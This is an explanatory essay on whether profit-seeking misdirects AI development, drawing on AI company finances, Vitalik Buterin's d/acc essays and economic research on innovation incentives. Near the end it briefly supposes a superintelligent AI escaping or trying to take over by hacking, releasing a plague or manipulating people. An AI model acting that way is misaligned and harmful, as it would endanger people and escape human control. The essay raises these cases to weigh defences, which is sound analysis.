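# Is profit maximisation a poor guide for the direction of AI development?

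## What it means for an AI company to maximise profit

A company maximises profit when it chooses whatever it expects to make the business worth most to its owners over time, which may mean losing money now. Most of the organisations that build the most capable AI models are companies with investors, so the pursuit of profit influences which kinds of AI exist, who can use them and how carefully they are made. People disagree about whether this influence is good. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote in November 2023 that "maximize profit" will not automatically lead to the directions of technology that people want. Others trust paying customers to choose better than any committee would, and some of the people who worry most about AI have started companies to build it.

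*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington security think tank CNAS, contrasts AI with nuclear energy to explain why market forces are likely to shape both what AI can do and where it spreads. Nuclear energy also has civilian and military uses, but private firms entered the field later in its development. European academics supplied the first ideas, the US government built the bomb, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then allowed companies to run power plants. With AI, companies have led while researchers are still discovering what the technology can do and what risks it carries.

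### What the companies sell and who pays for it

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Google can fund DeepMind from a large and profitable business, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent. Their finances are also easier to follow, because Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026 before selling shares to the public, and reporters have seen the figures OpenAI gives its investors.

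Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, while individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, and much of its growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Almost half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer and keep a fee. OpenAI sells to businesses too, but it also has a very large number of individual users. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The company also began to show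 advertisements in 2026.

CNAS distinguishes four markets: businesses, consumers, governments and the developer's own internal use. In the last, a company earns money from a model indirectly, for instance by using it to target advertisements better.

The AI industry's main expense is compute, which means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity needed to train models and run them. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent about $8.9 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the accounts that only $2.4 billion of this went on serving customers, while at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic had about 66 cents of each dollar of sales left after paying for serving customers, partners' fees and marketing.

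Selling the current model is profitable, but the company needs outside capital for the next one because it has to commit to chips and data centres long before it knows what that model will earn. Anthropic has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and some of its contracts run far longer. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, puts the company's spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, mostly for data centres and computing power, with about half due before the end of 2030. Anthropic must pay many of these bills whether or not it uses the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company would go bankrupt if it planned to grow tenfold in a year and grew only fivefold.

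Much of the capital comes from the firms that supply the computing. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. Both also rent it computing power, resell Claude and build competing models. Critics call these arrangements circular because the cash these companies invest comes back to them. In some other deals, a separate company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal of this kind raised $35 billion.

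The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, according to the company's prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. At that point the capital was mostly a reserve for future bills.

### Earnings, long-run value and legal duty

"Maximising profit" can mean making either this year's earnings or the company's expected long-run value as large as possible. It can also refer to the duty that directors owe to shareholders. People switch between these meanings, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

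The frontier companies are plainly not maximising this year's earnings. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The adjusted figure understates the loss because it leaves out pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the quarter according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Jin writes in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI had cut the prices of its latest models to gain market share, so it was not charging all it could.

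Anthropic was much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter. The two companies' revenue figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic too could have reported far higher short-term earnings. Its operating loss in the first half of the year was $693 million. Without the $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal use, it would have shown an operating profit of around $5 billion, at least until customers left for a competitor's newer model.

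Reported earnings can fall even as the owners' shares gain value. Anthropic's net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss.

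By maximising profit, economists and investors usually mean maximising expected long-run value. This is the sum of the profits the company might make in each future year, weighted by their probability and discounted because money later is worth less than money now. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion today and has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $200 billion ten years from now. If investors want a return of 10% a year, that $200 billion is worth about $77 billion today, and a one-in-five chance of it is worth about $15 billion. This is more than the run costs, so the run is worth doing by this measure, even though it has a four-in-five chance of losing the whole $10 billion.

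Investors are making bets of this sort on an unprecedented scale. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising about $81 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each and valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. The price closed that day at $97.17, for a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is about 26 times the company's annual sales, estimated as four times its third-quarter sales. The total raised later reached $93.5 billion when the underwriting banks took up an option on more shares, according to finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026), an investment column. Most of the proceeds went to the company rather than to earlier investors. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) describes a further $26 billion from seven technology companies,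 including $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, for shares that generally carry no votes. Despite its losses, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

A share price is only a rough guide to long-run value. Anthropic's fell below $83 soon after the sale and then recovered strongly, though nobody supposes that the company's prospects changed that much in two weeks. A more awkward problem is that a company can defend almost any decision as serving long-run value. It can argue that a price cut may win customers who stay, that a delay for safety testing may prevent a scandal, or that skipping the delay may win the market. We can therefore predict rather little from the claim that a company "maximised profit" until we know which future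 gains and losses its managers considered, and how likely they thought them.

Shareholders can also lose only what they invested, so a disaster that ruins the company counts the same in their calculation whether it harms nobody else or millions of people. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi makes the point darkly by noting that the two perform identically if AI kills everyone.

Directors' legal duty concerns what they owe shareholders, which differs from what managers in fact pursue. US directors ordinarily have wide latitude over how to serve shareholders' interests, but the duty is much tighter when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. Even if Twitter's directors had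 thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis says, his offer was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth that refusing it would have breached their duty. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic warned investors that its decisions may conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. On paper, the company has therefore reserved the right not to maximise profit in any of the three senses.

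### When profit-seeking serves the public

The economic case for profit is that it directs money and talent to whatever people value most. A seller earns money only if buyers think the product is worth more than its price, and rivals who can make it more cheaply push the price down towards the cost of production. Economists have formalised this idea in the first welfare theorem, which states that under certain conditions a market reaches a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. That outcome can still be unfair, since a few people may own nearly everything.

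The conditions are that sellers really compete, that buyers know what they are getting, and that the trade has no large effects on outsiders. AI meets these conditions unevenly. OpenAI's price cuts are consistent with real competition, but CNAS finds meaningful concentration both among the suppliers of chips and data centres and among the makers of models. Businesses and governments tend to be cautious buyers, so they are more likely to demand safety and security. Consumers often know much less than the seller, and when a company uses a model internally, there is no outside buyer to ask questions.

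An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price doesn't reflect it. If a criminal pays for a model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers, neither the criminal nor the AI company had to take the harm to patients into account. Externalities can also be good. A firm that uses AI to find and fix a flaw in widely used software also protects people who never paid for the work.

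A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they pay for it, so sellers have little reason to supply it. A published method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users would be a public good, because any developer could use it without paying the inventor.

Both ideas bear on the difference between private and social return. The private return on an innovation is what it earns its maker, and the social return is what it is worth to everyone, after subtracting any harms. An AI system that helped to find a cheap cure for malaria might earn its developer a modest fee and be worth far more to the people it saved. One that wrote highly persuasive scam messages could earn its maker a lot of money and have a negative social return. Profit is a good guide to what a company should build when the projects with higher private returns also have higher social returns, even if the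 two returns are not equal. If every project earned its maker a tenth of its worth to society, companies would invest too little overall, but they would still rank the projects correctly.

The speed of technology is how fast it advances overall, and its direction is which kinds of it people develop. Cheaper chips speed up AI of every sort, whereas using a fixed supply of chips for tools that defend computer networks, rather than tools that hold teenagers' attention, changes AI's direction. Someone can want AI to advance quickly but think companies are building the wrong things, or be content with what they are building but want all of it to come more slowly.

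### Motives other than profit

Besides money, the people who run these companies are motivated by scientific ambition and by fear, particularly that a less careful rival will develop advanced AI first. According to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI to build a company that more clearly put safety first. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Their motives matter unusually much because together they control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

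Such motives are hard to infer from a company's behaviour. Founders who fear a careless rival have reason to raise as much capital and train models as quickly as founders who want to be rich, and both will seek the same customers to pay for it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly", because only then do the two kinds of founder have reason to choose differently.

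## Buterin's claim that profit will not choose the right direction

Vitalik Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen released a "techno-optimist manifesto" calling for faster technological progress driven by free markets. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but argues that whether faster progress is good depends on which technologies it brings. People were already arguing about whether AI companies were moving too fast when the essay appeared, because OpenAI's board had just tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin in 2024 for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recalled that both Andreessen and an account devoted to warnings about AI killing everyone had shared the essay approvingly.

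### The argument step by step

Buterin begins with the benefits of technology. The main evidence is a chart of life expectancy in several countries over the past century. The world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward all appear as dips, but the gains from food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure are far larger. Buterin concludes that delaying technology by even ten years is very harmful.

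Buterin next argues that some kinds of technology do much more good than others. Some reliably make the world better, and some repair the harm that other technologies cause, as solar panels do for coal power. He thinks the world puts too much effort into some kinds and too little into others.

Buterin then says that the formula "maximize profit" will not "automatically" lead to the right kinds of technology. In other words, the projects with the highest private returns are not always those with the highest social returns. This claim is fairly modest, since it would hold even if profit led to good technologies most of the time.

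He concludes that governments, scientists, philanthropists and businesses, all influenced by public debate and culture, must choose the direction deliberately. This assumes that deliberate choice will do better than profit. Someone could agree that markets make mistakes and still expect committees to make worse ones. Buterin takes this worry seriously, and complains that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He therefore needs a way of choosing that doesn't depend on a few people being wise.

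Buterin thinks the choice of direction matters more for AI than for earlier inventions because AI is a new type of mind that may overtake our own. A mistake could end in human extinction or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. When he wrote, OpenAI was serving more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar tools would let 500 rulers control a country. He prefers AI that extends human thought instead of replacing it. For example, an artist and an image program might revise a picture together, whereas most image generators take one instruction and do the rest. He hopes people will eventually connect their brains to computers.

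### From differential technology development to d/acc

Others had already proposed developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. For example, if scientists will eventually be able to make both an engineered virus and a vaccine against it, the world is much safer if the vaccine comes first. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, call this approach differential technology development, and Buterin cites a 2022 account of it by University of Oxford researchers.

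Buterin calls his own version d/acc, a play on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, whose supporters want to speed up technology in general. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. A technology is defensive if it helps people protect themselves more than it helps anyone attack them. Buterin links defence to democracy through examples such as Switzerland, which is hard to invade and has an unusually decentralised government. Where attack is easy, people need a powerful protector, who may never give up that power.

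His examples include air filters and fast vaccines against pandemics, secure operating systems, and Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows corrections which users with opposing politics find helpful. Many such technologies would earn their makers much less than they are worth. For example, a school that filters its air also protects its pupils' families, but it can't charge them for that. Balvi, a fund for work on airborne diseases, requires its projects to be open source, which makes it harder to charge for the results. Its money came from a windfall of a cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu coin, so others could hardly copy its method of funding.

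Decentralisation makes the commercial problem worse, as Buterin acknowledged in a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025). A company can refuse non-payers access to a service it runs, but not to published software that works without the company. Profit may therefore favour centralised designs even when it leads companies to work on the right problem. Buterin notes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, are proprietary. This partly counts against his original claim, since companies are working on these technologies, though not in the open form he wants.

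It can also be hard to say which technologies are defensive. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. Asking whether a technology can kill doesn't help much, because a country could kill people by withholding a vaccine, and that wouldn't make the vaccine a weapon. Anyone who chooses technologies deliberately will sometimes misjudge them, so Buterin has to compare the mistakes of planners with those of markets.

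### The ozone layer, smog and solar panels

Most of Buterin's evidence is historical. He argues that later technologies often fix the problems of earlier ones, but only because people work to make that happen. Some of his examples support this better than others.

The best of them is the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning it, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol. A sceptic might suspect that the industry already had substitutes and that the treaty only confirmed what companies were about to do anyway. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested this by comparing molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. If chemical research had just been growing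 in general, research on both groups would have increased.

An earlier version of *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* reports that after the treaty, patents on CFC substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500%, relative to the comparison group. Dugoua finds that almost all of the research on substitutes came after the treaty. Before it, the main benefit of a substitute was that it would protect the ozone layer, which would have helped everyone whether or not they bought the product. Once governments restricted CFCs, refrigerator makers needed a replacement and would pay for one.

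Smog is a weaker example. Buterin describes the Great Smog of London in 1952 and says that people "made" the air improve. But he also notes that London's air was even dirtier in the late nineteenth century, so pollution had been falling for decades before Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. Some of that fall may have come from households switching from coal to gas and electricity, which people were willing to pay for because they were cleaner and more convenient at home. Buterin doesn't estimate how much of the improvement came from deliberate action.

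He also describes visits to China. In 2014 the smog there was bad enough to shorten lives by an estimated five years or more, but by 2020 the air often seemed as clean as in many Western cities. The government was running a large campaign against pollution in those years, and gradual changes in what consumers buy could hardly explain such a rapid improvement. China is better evidence for deliberate action than London is, though Buterin's account is partly personal impression.

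Solar power is the most useful example for thinking about profit. Buterin says solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik examined forty years of falling prices and calculated how much changes in each variable that determines a panel's cost had contributed.

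As a simplified example, suppose a square metre of solar panel costs *C* to make, receives *I* watts of sunlight and turns a fraction *e* of it into electricity. The cost per watt is then *C* / (*e* × *I*). If engineers raise *e* from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the cost per watt halves. MIT News reports that this fraction, called conversion efficiency, was the most important factor within the panel itself in reducing costs, and that government policies to help markets grow also played a critical role.

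The two findings are compatible because policy helps to explain why anyone paid to make the panels more efficient. From 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a fixed price for twenty years. This created customers for panels that were still far too expensive to compete with coal, which gave manufacturers a reason to build bigger factories and improve their products.

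We can't neatly divide the fall in cost between policy and profit, since much of the policy worked by making solar panels profitable. Cheap panels would probably have come much later without the policy. But if companies hadn't competed for the new customers, governments might have spent the same money on panels that stayed expensive. Buterin is right that profit alone didn't lead to cheap solar power, though profit-seeking did a lot to lower the cost once governments had chosen the direction.

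### Where Buterin still relies on profit

Buterin does not object to companies making money. He tells developers to "build profitable things" but to be much more selective about which ones, and expects to persuade more of them this way than by demanding that they stop. He also agrees with the accelerationists that governments can do great harm by delay, citing the slow approval of Covid tests and malaria vaccines.

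Some investors have acted on this advice. The essay inspired Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, to create a programme for defensive technology. The incubator pays participants' living costs for 12 weeks while they look for co-founders, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in the company they start. If many of these companies succeed, that would suggest that defensive technology had lacked founders and ideas more than paying customers.

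Buterin is more pessimistic about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. He wrote in 2023 that it "lacks economic incentives". This was too sweeping, because customers will pay more for a coding assistant that follows instructions than for one that deletes their files, which gives companies a strong incentive to fix failures that users notice. Companies have a much weaker incentive to fund research that makes an unprecedented worldwide disaster less likely, because nearly all of the benefit would go to people other than the customers paying for it.

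He also asked about banning extremely advanced AI research and requiring all permitted models to be open source, partly to weaken the profit motive. This fits poorly with his advice to build profitable things. A company that had to give its models away would earn much less from them, so it would have less reason to spend billions of dollars on training. That might slow all AI development without changing its direction much.

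Forces other than profit could also send AI in a bad direction. In the 2025 essay, Buterin named militaries as the most likely cause of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and expected governments to exempt them from safety rules. A reader on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, argued that developers can train AI most easily in fields where they can check its answers, so it may speed up science and engineering while philosophy and wisdom fall behind. A laboratory run by a charity would face the same problem.

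### From technologies to firms

In the 2024 interview, Buterin illustrated his position with a picture of a boy at a fork in the road. One road leads to a bright castle and the other to a dark one, and the boy can't stand still because a bear is chasing him. By then Buterin had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI leads to a terrible outcome from about 10% to 8% or 9%, mostly because progress had seemed slower than he expected. He also saw some signs that AI companies cared more about going slowly than they had eighteen months before, but he wasn't convinced this explained the slower progress.

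In his follow-up essay of January 2025, Buterin added that technologies that help people survive are often closely related to those that help them live well. Solar panels and batteries support economic growth and keep the lights on when a grid fails. Cheap medical scanners could help treat disease and connect brains to computers. He doesn't say so, but this overlap makes profit a better guide than his first essay implied. If a defensive technology also has everyday uses, customers will pay for those uses and everyone else will get the protection free.

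Buterin's *Balance of Power* (December 2025) concerns firms more than technologies, particularly why large profit-seeking firms drift from what society wants. Size alone can cause this, even if a large firm's managers are no greedier than a small firm's. Suppose a new safety rule would cost an industry $100 million, and a lobbying campaign to stop it would cost $5 million. A firm with 1% of the market would save only $1 million, so it wouldn't pay for the campaign alone. A hundred such firms could share the bill, but each would prefer the others to pay. A firm with half the market would save $50 million, so it would pay for the campaign itself.

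The same calculation can benefit the public. If a safety technique costs $5 million to invent and would save the whole industry $100 million in accidents, the large firm has reason to pay for it, but the small firm doesn't. A large firm also has more to lose if an accident turns the public against AI. So it matters a great deal whether a dominant AI company can gain more by preventing harm or by blocking rules against it.

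Buterin had learned from Ethereum how much effort it takes to stop one organisation from dominating. Many separate computers run the network, and at one time more than 70% of them used the same program, called Prysm, so a single error in it could have affected most of the network. The share later fell below 45%, which Buterin credits to a deliberate effort by the Ethereum community rather than an "automatic market process". He doubts that such efforts could keep several superintelligent AI systems in balance.

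### How should the market change?

Nielsen, who admires the essay, objects that Buterin never says which changes to markets are needed. Buterin asks developers to care about safety and security, but these are often public goods, so Nielsen sees the open question as how to make them relatively more profitable.

Nielsen suggests that a tax on AI could respond to its harms in much the way a carbon price does, and perhaps fund a basic income. A carbon price makes polluters pay for the harm from each tonne they emit, and officials don't have to decide whether wind or solar is the better replacement. An AI tax would be harder to design because there is no agreed unit for AI risk, and a tax on harm that has already happened would come too late for the worst cases.

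Nielsen's other example is the Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if the makers had earned ten times the profit, because companies would have more reason to prepare for the next pandemic. On this view, the problem is sometimes that valuable work earns too little profit.

Buterin gives a partial answer in his 2025 essay. He supports making people legally liable for harm and describes several ways of paying for public goods. One of these is quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100, but if 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project gets $10,000. A central fund pays the extra $9,900. The formula rewards projects that many people value, as we would want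 for public goods.

Buterin acknowledges that quadratic funding can become a popularity contest in which well-known applications get money and the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. He adds that it gives people no way to say that a project is harmful, so in the extreme it would fund both sides of a war. He once proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many users hated it.

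Because people are bad at judging overall value, his latest scheme, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. In one study of how people judge value, they offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Jurors answer only a small sample of the questions, and competing AI models fill in the rest. The models that best match the jurors' answers get more weight.

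These schemes help decide who should receive money, but somebody still has to supply it. No public goods fund of this kind has anything close to the billions of dollars Anthropic alone spends developing its models. The economist Eli Dourado (2024), in *The political economy of d/acc*, is more hopeful, because economic history has many cases of private groups providing public goods. Those cases show that private provision is possible, but not that it would be large or quick enough for AI, so I think Nielsen's objection still mostly holds.

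### When the first failure is fatal

Another LessWrong reader attacked the historical examples. Londoners had lived with smog for generations before they cleaned the air, and CFCs were damaging the ozone layer for years before governments acted. In each case people reacted to a problem they could already see, but if a superintelligent AI turned against humanity, there might be nobody left to react.

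Buterin's account of AI makes this objection stronger, since he fears that the leading system could pull ahead too fast for anyone to restore the balance. In the 2024 interview he explained that this depends on the kind of growth. If two AI systems both double in ability every year and one starts 10% ahead, it is still 10% ahead after five years. But if more capable systems also improve at a faster rate, the leader always grows faster than its rival, and a small lead becomes a huge one.

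Another LessWrong reader replied that growth may not work like this, arguing that if each increase in computing power brings a smaller gain in ability, people with weaker but reliable AI and far more hardware could defeat an escaped system. The argument depends on diminishing returns, an assumption that may well be false.

Buterin replies that people can build defences before the first attack. An AI that wanted to take over might hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and he proposes stronger defences against each. Secure software and clean indoor air would help even if nobody had foreseen the particular attack. But profit is likely to help least here, because customers are least willing to pay for protection against something that has never happened. Defence may also be harder than attack. The reader who worried about philosophy noted that training an AI to manipulate people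 is fairly simple, while training one to help them resist manipulation is much harder.

Buterin has conceded part of the objection. He said the most compelling criticism of his first essay was that speeding up good technologies won't be enough if superintelligence is only a few years away, and that governments would then also have to slow down dangerous ones. So in 2025 he added a proposal to pause most of the world's large-scale computing in an emergency. He sees the pause as a way to give people time to build better defences, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

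Nielsen has a related worry about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. People have given up profitable products such as asbestos and CFCs, but only after the damage became clear. If recipes for ruin exist, Nielsen thinks the only sensible policy is to avoid discovering them, but a company that earns its money from new discoveries has little reason to hold back.

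## Why economists expect markets to misdirect innovation

Buterin used the examples of smog, solar panels and the ozone layer to argue that profit alone will not lead to the right technologies. Economists argue more generally that profit misdirects research when the gap between private and social returns is wider in some fields than in others.

The amount people spend on a product can be a poor guide to how much it benefits them. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu notes in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) that in the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies show that the supplements work. A company that chose its research by market size would work on supplements rather than antibiotics.

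### Two projects and one research team

Suppose a company has one research team, which can work on project A or project B. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Project | Cost | Earns its maker | Worth to society | Profit | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150 | 130 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 100 | 105 | 300 | 5 | 200 |

Suppose a company can fund one of two projects, each costing 100. Project A is an app that customers value at exactly the 150 they pay for it, and that does 20 of harm to other people. Project B is a way of preventing a disease. Its customers pay 105, and it provides another 195 of benefit, either to people who pay nothing or to customers who value it above its price. The company picks A because it yields a profit of 50 rather than 5. Society gets a net value of 30 from A, but would have got 200 from B.

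Charging the company 20 for the harm that A does would not change its choice, because A's profit would fall only to 30, still well above B's 5. Paying the company more than 45 to carry out B would change its choice, because B's profit would then exceed A's 50. If the government does both, a payment of just over 25 is enough. Most of society's loss in this example comes from B not being carried out, and a penalty for A's harm does little about that.

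Suppose instead that every maker keeps half of what its project is worth to society. A would earn 65 and B would earn 150, so the company would rightly pick B. But no company would then carry out A, because it would earn less than it costs, even though its value to society exceeds its cost. In general, if a project costs *C*, is worth *V* to society and earns its maker a share *s* of that worth, the maker earns *sV*/*C* per dollar spent. When *s* is the same for every project, it doesn't affect which one earns the most per dollar. In the table, the company wrongly picks A over B because A's maker receives 115% of its project's social value, while B's maker receives 35%.

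This affects what kind of help is useful. Giving every research project a grant of 20 would leave A as far ahead of B as before. Many economists favour general support like this, such as tax credits for research, and think governments should leave the choice of projects to the market. That would be good advice if the gap were the same for every project.

The example also depends on scarcity. If the company could hire a second team at the same cost, it would carry out both projects, because B earns a small profit. Misdirection is therefore worst where projects compete for the same few people or machines, as AI projects do for skilled researchers and advanced chips. But if B earned 95 instead of 105, it would lose money, and the company would not carry it out even with researchers to spare.

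### How much of an innovation's value its maker keeps

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value they create innovators keep on average. He compared productivity growth in US businesses outside farming with their profit margins between 1948 and 2001. If innovators kept most of the value they created, margins would have risen sharply whenever productivity grew quickly, but they rose only a little.

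Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 7% of the gain from an innovation in its first year. He assumes this share then shrinks by about 20% a year, as patents expire and rivals copy the idea or improve on it. If an invention saves the economy $100 a year, its maker gets about $7 of extra profit at first and only about $2.60 five years later. Over an innovation's whole life, with future gains discounted, the maker keeps about 2.2% of the gain. Nordhaus's estimates of this lifetime share range from 1.3% to 3.3%.

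This figure sounds more extreme than it is, because Nordhaus counts only profit above the normal return on investment. A company that spends $1 billion on research and earns an ordinary return on it counts as having captured nothing. His data also could not show both how much innovators keep at first and how quickly they lose it, so he took the rate of loss, 20%, from other research. And productivity figures leave out most harms to outsiders, such as pollution, so he measured the benefits of innovation without subtracting those harms.

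Companies probably innovate too little, because they keep an average of only 2.2% of what their innovations are worth. This average would not be evidence of misdirected innovation if the share were the same in every industry, but it differs a great deal. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the study, contrasts weather forecasting with medicines. Better forecasting methods are public knowledge, so everyone benefits from them through lower prices, whereas a drug company with a strong patent can keep a large part of what its drug is worth. Farming is closer to forecasting, since its productivity has grown very quickly without making farmers or the makers of farm equipment unusually profitable.

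Nordhaus used his estimate to explain the dot-com boom. Shares in computer, software and communications firms rose by nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that this rise would have been justified if the firms could keep 90% of the value of their innovations. If they kept 7%, like innovators elsewhere, their value should have risen by about $410 billion. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again found that producers captured a tiny fraction of the gains.

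AI companies may keep more of the value they create than the dot-com firms did, because they can sell access to a model without letting anyone copy it. But investors who have paid for large future profits will want a company to work in areas where it can keep an unusually large share of the value. These may not be the areas where the total value is largest.

### Cancer drugs and the patent clock

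The best evidence that profit changes the direction of research comes from cancer research, in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013). A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file for one when they discover a compound, long before they can sell it. They must first run trials, which for cancer drugs usually have to show that patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly when patients have little time left, but takes much longer when most would survive for many years anyway.

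Two prostate cancer studies from 2011 illustrate the difference. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, and took 3 years. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, and took 18. A company that filed a 20-year patent on the day each trial began would have had 17 years of protected sales from the first treatment and 2 from the second. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

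Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread widely, about 10% of whom live for five years, compared with around 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom live that long. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, while fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

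This pattern could have other causes. For example, drugs for early cancers could be harder to find. Budish and colleagues checked this with leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. Regulators often accept changes in blood cells and bone marrow as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so companies don't have to wait for survival data. Among these cancers, those with longer survival did not have fewer trials. If these cancers had attracted more research because they are easier to treat, they should have had more trials than other cancers at every level of survival. But where patients died quickly, and using the earlier evidence saved no time, they had about as many trials as other cancers.

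It could also be reasonable to prefer quick research, because patients benefit sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared companies with public funders, who don't depend on patents. Each ten-percentage-point increase in five-year survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public funders share much of this preference for speed, but it is stronger among companies, as we would expect if profit distorts their choices. The comparison is imperfect because about half of the trials had no information on who paid, and public trials often study new uses of existing drugs, so they may partly reflect companies' priorities.

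Budish and colleagues estimate that if trials for other cancers had been as quick as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have lived a total of about 890,000 more years. At $100,000 per year of life, that is worth $89 billion, with a margin of error from $7 billion to $172 billion. The profit motive doesn't explain the whole loss, since faster trials would help patients even if a charity developed every drug.

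We also can't say how much of the distortion comes from impatient investors and how much from the patent rule, which governments wrote. The study supports the claim that profit can misdirect research under current laws, and better laws might remove part of the problem. Public money can also change what is profitable. A long-running government study in Framingham, Massachusetts, found that high blood pressure and high cholesterol lead to heart disease. Regulators then let companies test heart drugs by measuring changes in blood pressure and cholesterol instead of waiting for deaths, and several of the main heart drugs reached the market this way. No single company had much reason to pay for the Framingham study, because its rivals would have benefited just as much.

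### The size of the distortion

Acemoglu built a model to estimate how far the market's choice of research differs from the best one. A fixed number of scientists choose between two technologies, and each scientist works on the one where a new invention would earn the most. Their choice can differ from the best one because one technology does more harm to third parties or has a higher markup, which is the percentage by which the price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. A high markup attracts scientists even though it means fewer people buy the product.
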